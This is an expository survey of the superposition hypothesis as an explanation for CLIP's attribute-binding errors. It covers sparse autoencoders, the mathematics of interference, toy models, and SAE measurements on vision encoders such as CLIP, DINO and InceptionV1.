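# Superposition as an explanation for failures of vision models: the evidence from sparse-feature analysis

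## What superposition is and how sparse autoencoders look for it

According to the superposition hypothesis, a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for those properties overlap. When several properties are present at once, each one would then interfere with the reading of the others. Researchers have used this hypothesis to explain a common mistake of models that match pictures with text. The best known of these models, CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, tends to accept the caption "a green square" for a picture of a red square beside a green circle. Under the hypothesis, this happens because interference can make the output fit a combination of properties that the picture does not contain.

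The example comes from *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, in which Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) gave CLIP this picture and caption and drew a heat map of the regions that raised the score. The map highlighted both the red square and the green circle, but it covers only one image and doesn't measure how often CLIP makes errors. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this by giving CLIP two captions for each scene, one correct and one with the attributes of the two objects swapped, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time on one set of rendered scenes, and 51% and 50% of the time on two others.

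*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) tested whether CLIP could pick the right caption for a picture from five options. With one object in the picture, CLIP was right 92% of the time. With two objects, and with two of the four wrong captions made by swapping colours and shapes, it was right 31% of the time on the same eight colour-shape pairs (27% on a larger group of pairs and 7% on a group of two). The 31% is close to the score of about 33% expected from a model that detected every colour and shape perfectly but not which went together, because such a model would usually be left with three candidate captions.

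The missing ability, representing which attribute belongs to which object, is called binding. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) sets a strict test for it. A model must score every colour and shape in the scene above every absent one, and every object in the scene above every absent combination of colour and shape. The paper reports that CLIP is reliable on individual concepts but struggles with combinations.

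Superposition explains this failure only if features overlap inside the network, the overlap causes errors, and those errors include this one. The overlap could be harmless, or it could cause other errors while CLIP confuses squares and circles for another reason, such as failing to record the pairing in a usable form. Evidence of overlap is much easier to collect than evidence for the other two claims, so it is tempting to treat it as proof of all three.

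### Activations, features and directions

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer outputs a list of m numbers, called its activations. This list is a vector, h, which represents a point in an m-dimensional space called the activation space.

A feature is a property of the input, such as "red" or "curved edge", that a network represents with some strength. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more precise definitions and fully trusted none of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that a person understands, which excludes regularities nobody has named yet, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might have discovered. The third, which they had in mind as they wrote, counts a property as a feature if a large enough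 network would reliably give it a neuron of its own. They concede that this is slightly circular. It also leaves open whether "red square" is a feature alongside "red" and "square", since a large enough network might well give the combination its own neuron.

The linear representation hypothesis connects features to activations. Each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ in activation space, and the activation vector is approximately the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength fᵢ of its feature on the current input:

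h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ

If an image is strongly red and slightly curved, h includes a large multiple of the "red" direction and a small multiple of the "curved edge" direction. The hypothesis is only that the network represents its results linearly. Detecting a dog snout from pixels still takes many nonlinear steps.

The best-known support for the hypothesis comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues add an argument from how networks are built. Most of a network's computation is multiplication by weight matrices, and a neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly the better the match, so a layer naturally outputs a feature as a strength along a direction. A single neuron in the next layer can then pick up the feature in one step. The hypothesis always refers to a particular list of properties,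 so a layer may satisfy it for colours but not for spatial relations.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors, which other systems use for classification, for retrieval or as the image input of a vision-language model. Most of the encoders discussed here are vision transformers. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, and its attention layers compare every token with every other one, so the computation they need grows with the square of the number of tokens. Treating each pixel as a token would take too much computation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes how the network instead cuts the image into square patches and maps each patch to a token with one linear projection. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives HW/P² tokens. The version of CLIP that Vaithinathan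 Aravindan and colleagues examined takes images of 224 by 224 pixels in patches of 14 by 14, which makes 256 patch tokens.

The network also adds an extra token, usually called the class token, to the start of the sequence. This token corresponds to no part of the image, but it passes through all the layers with the patch tokens and gathers information from them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, used the class token's final state to represent the whole image.

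The choice of token matters when a researcher studies combinations of features. The patches over the red square and the patches over the green circle start out as separate vectors, while the summary token has to hold both shapes in one vector. The separation is only rough in later layers, because attention moves information between tokens. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues note that vision transformers tend to use uninformative background patches to pool information from elsewhere in the image.

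*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which pairs a vision encoder with a text encoder, and trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each encoder outputs one vector, and the score for an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the inner product divided by the product of the lengths. *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) describes how training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, scores all N² combinations of an image and a caption, and adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N true pairs and lower those of the N² − N false ones.

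During this training, CLIP's vision encoder develops features as a by-product of learning to tell captions apart. Nobody gives it a list of colours or shapes, so researchers have to look for its features afterwards.

### The two conditions

An m-dimensional space has room for at most m directions that are all perpendicular to one another. A layer that represents more than m features must therefore let some feature directions overlap, meaning that their inner product is not zero. These overlaps can be small because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. But a classical bound, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, implies that among 10,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.03 or more in absolute value. A single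 overlap of that size hardly matters, but a feature may overlap with thousands of others.

Overlap alone would be a poor definition of superposition, because it says nothing about whether the network can still use what it has stored. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore require two things of a set of features. Every feature in the set must have a direction that overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set. And a single decoder, meaning one function from h back to feature values, must recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. For feature i, with the decoder's estimate written f̂ᵢ, the accuracy is

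Rᵢ² = 1 − mean[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / variance(fᵢ)

and it must reach at least 1 − ε for a tolerance ε that the researcher chooses. With ε = 0.05, the squared error may be at most 5% of the feature's variance. A score of 1 is perfect recovery, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

Features can overlap in a way that makes them impossible to recover. Suppose a layer stored "red" and "square" along exactly the same direction and had nothing else to tell them apart. Then h would contain only the sum of their strengths, and no decoder could separate a red circle from a green square. Prieto and colleagues would not count this as superposition, because the layer has lost the distinction.

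Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear map is enough to recover a feature, and non-linear if the recovery needs a nonlinear step. In a small example from Shi and colleagues, a network stores two rare features at opposite ends of a single axis. A decoder with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of either. A linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to activations) can therefore score badly on a feature that the network stores and uses.

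The accuracy in the definition is an average over inputs. A feature's estimated value can have an R² of 0.95 and still be wrong on nearly every image where the feature appears with a particular other feature, if such images are rare. The definition therefore allows the mistakes that superposition is supposed to explain, but doesn't imply that they happen.

Elhage and colleagues instead arrange the feature directions as the columns of a matrix W and say that a linear representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. Two directions at 60 degrees, with no others in their plane, don't count as superposition under this test because a linear map can undo their overlap exactly, but they meet both conditions of the newer definition. The two tests agree when there are more recoverable features than dimensions, which is the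 case that matters for explaining CLIP's errors.

Interference is the error that other active features add to the readout of a feature when their directions overlap with its own. Overlap can also help reconstruction, although much of the literature assumes that interference is harmful. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on word occurrences and found that words which appear together, such as "December" and "Christmas", took overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped reconstruct the other. Overlap between two features is therefore not enough to show that either degrades the readout of the other.

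### Polysemantic neurons

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from single neurons. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, in a layer whose design makes individual coordinates special, for example by applying a ReLU to each. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, gives the example of a neuron that activates for images of cats and images of cars. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not prove superposition.

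In an example with two neurons and two features, "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "square" has the direction (0, 1), so neuron 1 responds only to red and neuron 2 only to square. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes "red" to (0.71, 0.71) and "square" to (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 now goes up for red and down for square, and neuron 2 goes up for both. Each neuron therefore responds to both features, but the inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The directions do not overlap, and rotating back recovers the strengths of both features without error. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to argue that superposition must be a property of feature directions, not of neurons, because rotation preserves the angles between the directions.

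Polysemantic neurons can also appear in a network that has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes how this can happen by chance. Before training, every neuron is slightly aligned with some features at random, and if training favours sparse activity, it strengthens the neuron most aligned with each feature. Two unrelated features may happen to have the same most-aligned neuron. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of sharing a neuron in this way, so about 32 pairs start out on a shared neuron although the layer has four neurons for every feature. Training separates some of these pairs, and the features in the rest still overlap, although a shortage of dimensions did not cause this.

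So a polysemantic neuron may result from superposition, a rotation of the features relative to the neurons, or chance in the starting weights. This weakens any argument that infers superposition directly from polysemantic neurons, including that of Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, who take CLIP neurons that respond to both circles and squares as proof of superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

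To test for superposition in a trained network, a researcher needs the feature directions, which aren't known in advance. The researcher has to infer them from activation vectors alone, though running more images through the network produces as many of these as needed. Each vector must be split into feature directions and strengths when both are unknown. Infinitely many splits fit equally well, so the researcher needs a further assumption to choose among them. The usual one is sparsity, which means that only a few of the network's features are active on any one input. For example, most pictures contain no dog snouts, so a dog-snout feature would usually be inactive.

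A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns this assumption into a training objective. It sits outside the network under study, whose weights stay fixed. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, set out the standard form, which in the notation used here has two steps:

z = σ(Eh + a)

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix E, adds an offset a and applies a function σ. The result is z, a list of n numbers, most of them zero. Each number is the value of one latent, which is a candidate for a feature of the network. The decoder then multiplies z by a matrix D and adds an offset b, which gives ĥ, the reconstruction of h. The columns of D are the dictionary, one direction for each latent. The second equation has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with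 latents in place of feature strengths and dictionary directions in place of feature directions. If training goes well, a column of D lies close to some feature direction wᵢ, and its latent tracks the feature's strength fᵢ.

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty, λS(z), that grows with the activity of the latents. In older designs, σ is a ReLU and S is the sum of the latent values. This penalises the size of the values as well as the number of active latents, so it shrinks values that should be large. Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language model, reduced this shrinkage by penalising only the number of active latents. Another common design, top-k, needs no penalty because σ keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. A variant fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, so that a complicated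 input can use more latents than a simple one. Many designs add another term to the loss to reactivate latents that have stopped responding to any input.

Papers commonly describe the result with three numbers. The number of active latents, often written L0, is the average number of nonzero entries in z per input. The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between h and ĥ, which papers often convert into a share of variance explained. The dictionary width, n, is the total number of latents, often given as a multiple of the layer's dimension, m. For example, an SAE on a layer with 1,024 dimensions might have a width of 16,384, sixteen times the dimension, and an L0 of 32. It would then use about 0.2% of its latents, on average, to describe each activation vector.

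A low reconstruction error means little unless the L0 is reported with it. If the sparsity rule is loose enough, an SAE with more latents than dimensions can copy its input exactly using a dictionary unrelated to the network's features. If the rule is too tight, the reconstruction leaves out features that are present. Researchers choose k largely by trial and error, and Lee and colleagues complain that the choice has no principled justification.

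Lee and colleagues observe that an SAE assumes both hypotheses by design, the linear one through its decoder and superposition through the choice of n greater than m. The researcher sets n before training, so a dictionary with sixteen times as many directions as the layer has dimensions is not evidence that the network has that many features.

### Where the idea came from

The observation that one unit can help represent several things is older than modern deep learning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces it to connectionist work by Hinton in 1981, and identifies a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues as the first in the machine-learning literature to report polysemantic neurons. Neuroscientists call the phenomenon mixed selectivity.

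The idea that the mixture is a sum that one can separate again comes partly from work on language. Arora and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector for a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. They recovered the senses by sparse coding, the older technique on which sparse autoencoders build. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, reached a similar view by studying the image classifier InceptionV1, where they found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also followed a clean car detector into the next layer, where the network spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. They called this arrangement superposition.

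In these studies, no one knew the true features, so no one could check the findings against them. Elhage and colleagues made this check possible in 2022 by using small ReLU networks and synthetic data. They showed that such networks store more features than they have dimensions once the features are sparse enough. They acknowledged the earlier speculation and their uncertainty about how far the result carries over to real networks.

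The first SAE experiments in this line also used data whose true features were known. Lee and colleagues recount that in 2022 Sharkey and co-workers built dense vectors out of sparse features, and that an SAE recovered those features accurately when the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. In 2023 Huben and colleagues applied the method to a real network, the small language model Pythia-70M. The SAE's latents were often easy to interpret, but there was no list of true features to compare them with.

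## How overlapping features produce errors on combinations

### Signal and interference

The simplest way to read the strength of "red" from an activation vector h, and the one open to a single neuron in the next layer, is to take the inner product of h with the direction of "red". Under the linear representation hypothesis, and with directions of length 1, the reading for feature i is

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

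The first term is the signal, the true strength of feature i. The second is the interference, which adds up every other feature's strength multiplied by its overlap with feature i. Another feature disturbs the reading of "red" only if it is active and its direction overlaps with that of "red".

Suppose an image contains nothing red, but three other features are active at strength 1, and their directions have inner products of 0.2, 0.15 and −0.05 with the direction of "red". The reading for "red" is then 0.3 instead of 0, which causes no error if the detector reports red only above 0.5. Two more active features with overlaps of 0.15 each would raise the reading to 0.6, and the detector would wrongly report red, even though none of the five overlaps is large enough to cause the error alone.

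A better reading vector can sometimes remove the interference, as with the two directions at 60 degrees, whose overlap a linear map can undo. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) do this for two features, "cat" and "happy", by giving each a reading vector perpendicular to the other's direction. Interference therefore depends on the inner products between one feature's reading vector and the other features' directions. If a layer has more features than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can remove all the interference.

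Interference causes no visible error on most inputs. An inactive feature has strength 0, so when features are sparse, the interference is a sum of only a few nonzero terms. Some of these terms are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. A nonlinear step can then remove much of what is left. For example, if the next layer computes ReLU(wᵢ·h + b) with a bias b of −0.3, every reading below 0.3 becomes zero.

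The bias also lowers correct readings by 0.3 and deletes any feature weaker than that. Longer feature directions can make up for part of this loss. The bias does not help when interference exceeds 0.3, or when negative interference lowers the reading of a feature that is present. Both kinds of interference become more likely as more features are active at once.

### What the toy autoencoder learned

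The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues compress a list of feature strengths, f, into a shorter vector, h, and then rebuild the list:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network reads the features back along their own directions, the columns of W. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over inputs of

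L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that the researchers choose.

When the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance, it represented more of the features as they became sparser. When every feature was always active, it gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

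The loss explains why the ReLU matters. Without it, Elhage and colleagues show, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second rises with every overlap, positive or negative, and it always rises by enough to make an extra feature not worth having. With the ReLU, and with a single feature active at strength 1, the second sum becomes

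Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

Negative overlaps now cost nothing, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones.

Overlap is harmless in this way only when one feature is active. When several are active, their interference adds up and can also lower the readings of the features that are present. But sparse data contain few such inputs. If five features are each independently active 5% of the time, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, and only 2% have two or more. Errors on combinations therefore add little to the average loss, even if the network gets every combination wrong. More data of the same kind would not correct this. Elhage and colleagues note that superposition remains the best solution when features are sparse, even with unlimited data.

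In a larger toy model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into small groups, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Many of these groups were perpendicular to one another, so features in one could not interfere with features in another. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an opposite pair on the remaining axis. "Rock" interferes with the reading of "paper" but not of "heads". The study proves that toy models fall into separate subspaces like these once the features use up all the available capacity.

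Elhage and colleagues found these shapes almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect that they are partly specific to the toy model. Shi and colleagues report that a different loss can produce one large group instead of many small ones. Researchers therefore have to measure which features overlap in a trained vision model, because they cannot infer it from the toy geometry.

The features in these experiments were independent, whereas in photographs fur and ears tend to appear together, so Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on sets of features that were always active together and on sets in which only one feature could be active at a time. Features that occurred together had perpendicular directions if there was room. With less room, their directions moved closer together, so that each feature raised the reading of the other. With even less room, the network merged them into a single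 direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together overlapped, mostly with negative inner products.

This arrangement works well as long as new inputs resemble the training data, because the largest harmful overlaps are between features that rarely occur together. When an image does contain two such features, their overlap can cause an error.

Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words were more common in their autoencoders when training used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Overlap inside a cluster helps with familiar combinations but can mislead on unfamiliar ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July". In Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, "Christmas" and "December" overlapped positively, so a text about Christmas in July would raise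 the reading for "December" even though the month is wrong. When the overlap is negative, an unusual combination can instead lose features that are present.

### Two, three and five features

Suppose two rare features lie at opposite ends of one axis, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Each feature is either 0 or 1, and is active with probability p independently of the other. If only the first is active, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1, which is also correct. Both are active with probability p², and in that case h and both readings are 0, so the network gives the same output as it would if neither feature were active.

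With p = 0.01, both features are active on one input in 10,000. The readings are wrong on every such input, yet the R² of each feature, which Shi and colleagues calculate as 1 − p/(1 − p), is 0.99. If the network instead used the axis for only one feature, it would make an error whenever the other was active, which is one input in 100. The expected squared error is 2p² for the shared axis and p for the dedicated one, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

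Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives every pair an inner product of −0.5. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, so the result is exact. When two features are active at strength 1, each of them reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength, and the third correctly reads 0. When all three are active at the same strength, their directions sum to zero, so every feature reads 0. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

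The error with two active features is less serious because the vector h still contains the information needed to correct it. A decoder that reconstructed h from the fewest active features would recover both strengths exactly, but no decoder can separate two inputs that produce the same activation vector.

In these two cases features disappear, but in the pentagon an absent feature can also appear. The pentagon's five directions, numbered in order around the circle, have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have an inner product of 0.31, and all other pairs −0.81. When only one feature is active, a bias of −0.31 removes the false readings of its neighbours but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

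When features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and 0.31 is left after the bias. The output therefore contains feature 2, which is absent from the input, and neither of the features that are present. If features 1 and 2 are active instead, each reads 1.31, which the bias reduces to 1, and the other three read zero, so the network reproduces this pair exactly.

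An error like the one on features 1 and 3 could lead CLIP to match the caption "a green square" to a picture of a red square beside a green circle. This would require a conjunction feature, a single feature for a combination such as "green square", whose direction overlaps with the directions of "red square" and "green circle". Interference between the separate features "green" and "square" cannot explain the error in the same way, because both are in the picture. A layer with only separate features would make this error even without interference, because it lacks binding, the information about which color belongs to which shape.

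### Random directions in 1,024 dimensions

In a layer as wide as those of real networks, the overlap between two features can be tiny, so the error depends on how many overlaps add up. For example, if a layer has 1,024 dimensions and its feature directions are random with length 1, the inner product of two directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√1024, or about 0.03.

Suppose k features are active at strength 1, and a detector reports a feature whenever its reading is above 0.5. The reading for an absent feature is only interference, the sum of k random overlaps. The interference has standard deviation √(k/1024). Treating it as Gaussian gives the chance that it exceeds 0.5, and multiplying that chance by 20,000 absent features gives the expected number of false detections. The detector misses a feature that is present if the other k − 1 features lower its reading by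 more than 0.5.

| Active features | Standard deviation of the interference | False detections among 20,000 absent features | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.004 | almost none |
| 20 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 240 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1,100 | 5 |

Going from 10 to 20 active features multiplies the number of false detections by about 800, although the standard deviation rises by only 41%. A reading has to be five standard deviations from its average to cross the threshold when 10 features are active, but only 1.6 when 100 are. With 100 active features, only about 8% of the features the detector reports are actually active. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut the false detections to about 250, but the detector would miss about 17 of the 100 active features instead of 5.

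Vompa checked this kind of Gaussian estimate by simulating smaller layers with 64 to 512 dimensions, 512 to 4,096 features and up to 24 active features. The estimate was close to the failure rate measured over 40,000 trials per setting when failures were rare.

These numbers assume random directions, which trained networks need not use, so they are not a forecast for CLIP. Training can separate features that often occur together, which would reduce errors on ordinary images, or cluster them, which would increase some overlaps far beyond 0.03. Real features also vary in strength, and weak ones are easier to lose. The number of features active at once in a real encoder is unclear, and the number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder is only a rough guide to it. A task may also depend on very few of the readings. With 100 active features, any particular absent feature has a 5% chance of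 being falsely detected, so a caption that depends on two or three features would usually be unaffected.

### How wide a layer has to be

The width a layer needs depends on whether its feature readings must be accurate for every combination of active features or only for most combinations. In a layer of width m, random directions overlap by about 1/√m. On a typical input, positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so k active features produce interference of about √k/√m. Keeping this below a tolerance τ requires a width of about k/τ². On the worst input, all k features push the reading in the same direction, so the interference is about k/√m and the required width is about k²/τ². In both cases, keeping the readings of F features within the tolerance at once multiplies the required width by a factor that grows with the logarithm of F.

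Garg and colleagues proved that the required width grows roughly as k² whichever feature directions and reading vectors one chooses. For one linear readout to work on every input with up to k active features, a width of order k² log F is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(F/k) is necessary. In a layer that is too narrow, at least one reading vector must have sizeable inner products with many feature directions, and k of those directions must push its reading the same way. Adding a bias and an activation function to each reading does not help much. A ReLU helps the pair of features on a single axis a great deal, but only because the two are rarely active together, and the proof has to cover every combination.

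The width a layer needs grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can store exponentially many features for its width if few are active at once. The number of active features is the main limit on a linear readout.

A decoder that considers all the features together can work with a narrower layer. Of all the lists of feature strengths that would produce h, it chooses the one with the smallest total strength. If the feature directions are suitable, this method, known as sparse optimisation, recovers every combination of up to k features exactly at a width of order k log(F/k). With 20,000 features, going from 10 to 100 active features multiplies this width by about 7, but multiplies k² log F by 100. Directions can be as far apart as possible and still be unsuitable. With three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, for example, the method fails when all three features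 are active.

It is unclear whether trained networks benefit from the guarantee that a search can recover the features exactly. A single layer takes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to each, which is much closer to the linear readout than to a search. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle carry out such a search step by step over several layers, but trained ones may not. The guarantee also assumes that h contains no noise. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, argue that this is unrealistic for trained networks, and that with noise, recovery gets worse when the relevant features overlap strongly.

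For a typical combination, even the linear readout needs far fewer than k² dimensions. Vompa proved that with random directions and a fixed set of active features, a width proportional to k log F is enough to make failure unlikely. With 20,000 features and no noise, the formula gives about 1,200 dimensions for 10 active features and about 12,200 for 100 to keep the error on every feature below 0.5 with at least 99% probability. The formula is conservative, since the Gaussian estimate for 10 active features puts the failure chance below 1% at 1,024 dimensions.

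Over a large range of widths, a layer is wide enough to read nearly all combinations of features correctly but too narrow to read every one. A model in this range could have high average accuracy and still fail consistently on particular combinations. An attacker could also search for the inputs that cause the worst errors, which fits the finding that the toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial inputs as superposition formed.

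Storing conjunction features also takes less width than computing them. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute pairwise combinations such as "red and square". A layer can store F such outputs in a width of order log F if few are active at once. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any ordered list of F combinations needs a width of at least order √(F log F). A network that computes only one particular list may need less, so the result does not show that CLIP is too narrow for the conjunction features it would need.

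### Five predictions

The interference formula and the toy models lead to five predictions about trained vision models. Most of these predictions also follow from other explanations, so confirming one is not always evidence for superposition.

Errors should increase with the number of active features, slowly at first and then steeply, as in the table. Nearly every theory predicts some increase, because crowded images are harder in many ways. A model that lacks binding would also make more errors as objects are added, since there are more ways to pair properties with the wrong objects. A more specific test would vary the numbers of features and objects separately. If interference is responsible, one object with many properties should produce as many errors as several plain objects that activate equally many features with similar overlaps. A lack of binding should produce no errors when there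 is only one object.

If superposition causes these errors, a model should confuse features whose directions overlap. Lu and colleagues tested a version of this prediction in small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model carries out commands such as "jump left twice". They estimated a direction for each word from its average activations, and scored each command by how much its words' directions overlapped. The models were less accurate on commands with more overlap. Lu and colleagues report that command length, co-occurrence and other training statistics do not explain this correlation, but it does not establish that overlap causes the errors. In vision, visual similarity could also explain such a correlation. Two dog breeds that look alike probably have similar directions, but a model could confuse them simply because their pixels are similar. A fair test has to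 compare pairs that look equally alike but whose directions overlap by different amounts.

If superposition causes these errors, they should be most common on combinations that are rare in training, because training does little to reduce harmful overlap between features that seldom occur together. This pattern alone would be weak evidence, since any system that learns from examples tends to do worse on rare cases. A better test is to compare equally rare combinations. Superposition predicts more errors on those with more harmful overlap, while a shortage of examples would affect them all alike.

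Widening the network or reducing the overlap between features should reduce the errors. In the calculation with 100 active features, going from 1,024 to 4,096 random dimensions lowers the expected number of false detections from about 1,100 to 14. But a wider network usually does better for other reasons too, and it may have room to compute conjunction features that solve the binding problem. Training could also use the extra width to represent more features instead of reducing the overlap between existing ones. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features. Reducing the overlap at a fixed width is therefore a better test than widening the network.

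The most telling prediction is that changing the overlap between two features, with everything else held fixed, should change the errors on inputs where both are active. The formula gives the direction and size of the change in each reading, and implies that inputs with only one of the two features should stay correct. Explanations that do not involve overlap do not predict this pattern. This prediction is also the hardest to test in a trained network, because moving a feature's direction means changing the weights that produce it, while the later layers still read it from its old direction. Any edit may therefore do damage unrelated to interference, so the experiment needs a control edit of the same size that leaves the overlap unchanged.

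## What sparse autoencoders find in vision encoders

Sparse autoencoders trained on vision encoders have produced thousands of latents, many of which people can describe, from curves at a particular angle to shadows in a scene. Most studies of vision encoders show only that latents are interpretable. Evidence for superposition must also show that there are more features than dimensions, that the features' directions overlap, and that a single decoder can recover their values.

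### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which computes an activation vector at each position of a grid laid over the image. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of its neurons that respond to curves, each neuron to its own range of orientations. No neuron responded strongly to orientations in the gaps between these ranges.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of the network, with dictionaries two to eight times as wide as the activations. In mixed3b, the layer with the curve neurons, Gorton used only one branch, a group of neurons that share a filter size, to save computation. Gorton then showed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the known neurons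 detect.

The SAEs also split up neurons that respond to several things. They split an early neuron that previous researchers could not classify into latents for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns. A neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, which makes it a likely candidate for superposition. The SAE described it mainly with three latents: one for each orientation, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the combined latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the combined latent's largest activation fell, and those of the two single-curve latents grew. This fits the suspicion, but changing the penalty also changes which dictionary minimises the training loss, regardless of what the network represents.

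These results show only that some latents are interpretable. Gorton presents them as examples rather than a systematic test, and reports neither the number of active latents nor the reconstruction error. Superposition could explain a curve detector that matches no single neuron, but so could perpendicular features that don't line up with individual neurons.

In an appendix, Gorton trained an SAE on all branches of mixed3b together. Even the latent most concentrated on the curve branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many latents were spread over several branches. An SAE trained on one branch therefore captures only part of such features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses top-k SAEs to study how features are spread across branches and gives examples of what it calls cross-layer superposition.

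### How many latents are active in CLIP and DINO

The largest set of measurements on vision transformers comes from *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit released with more than 80 trained SAEs. These SAEs cover all twelve layers of CLIP ViT-B/32 and of a DINO encoder of the same size. DINO learns from images without captions or labels. Both encoders use 768 dimensions per token, and the SAE dictionaries have 49,152 latents, 64 times as many. For CLIP, *Prisma* includes SAEs trained on all tokens, on the class token only and on the patches only.

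The CLIP SAEs used more than 500 active latents per patch, which surprised the researchers. Good SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a language model, explain a similar share of the variance with between 12 and 74 active latents per token.

Joseph and colleagues list some much higher values. In the CLIP SAEs trained on all tokens, an average of 718 to 2,068 latents were active, depending on the layer, and 91% to 99% of the variance was explained. The average exceeded the layer's 768 dimensions in eleven of the twelve layers for CLIP and nine of twelve for DINO. An SAE with 1,500 active latents uses only 3% of its dictionary, but with more active latents than dimensions, it could copy its input without finding the network's own features.

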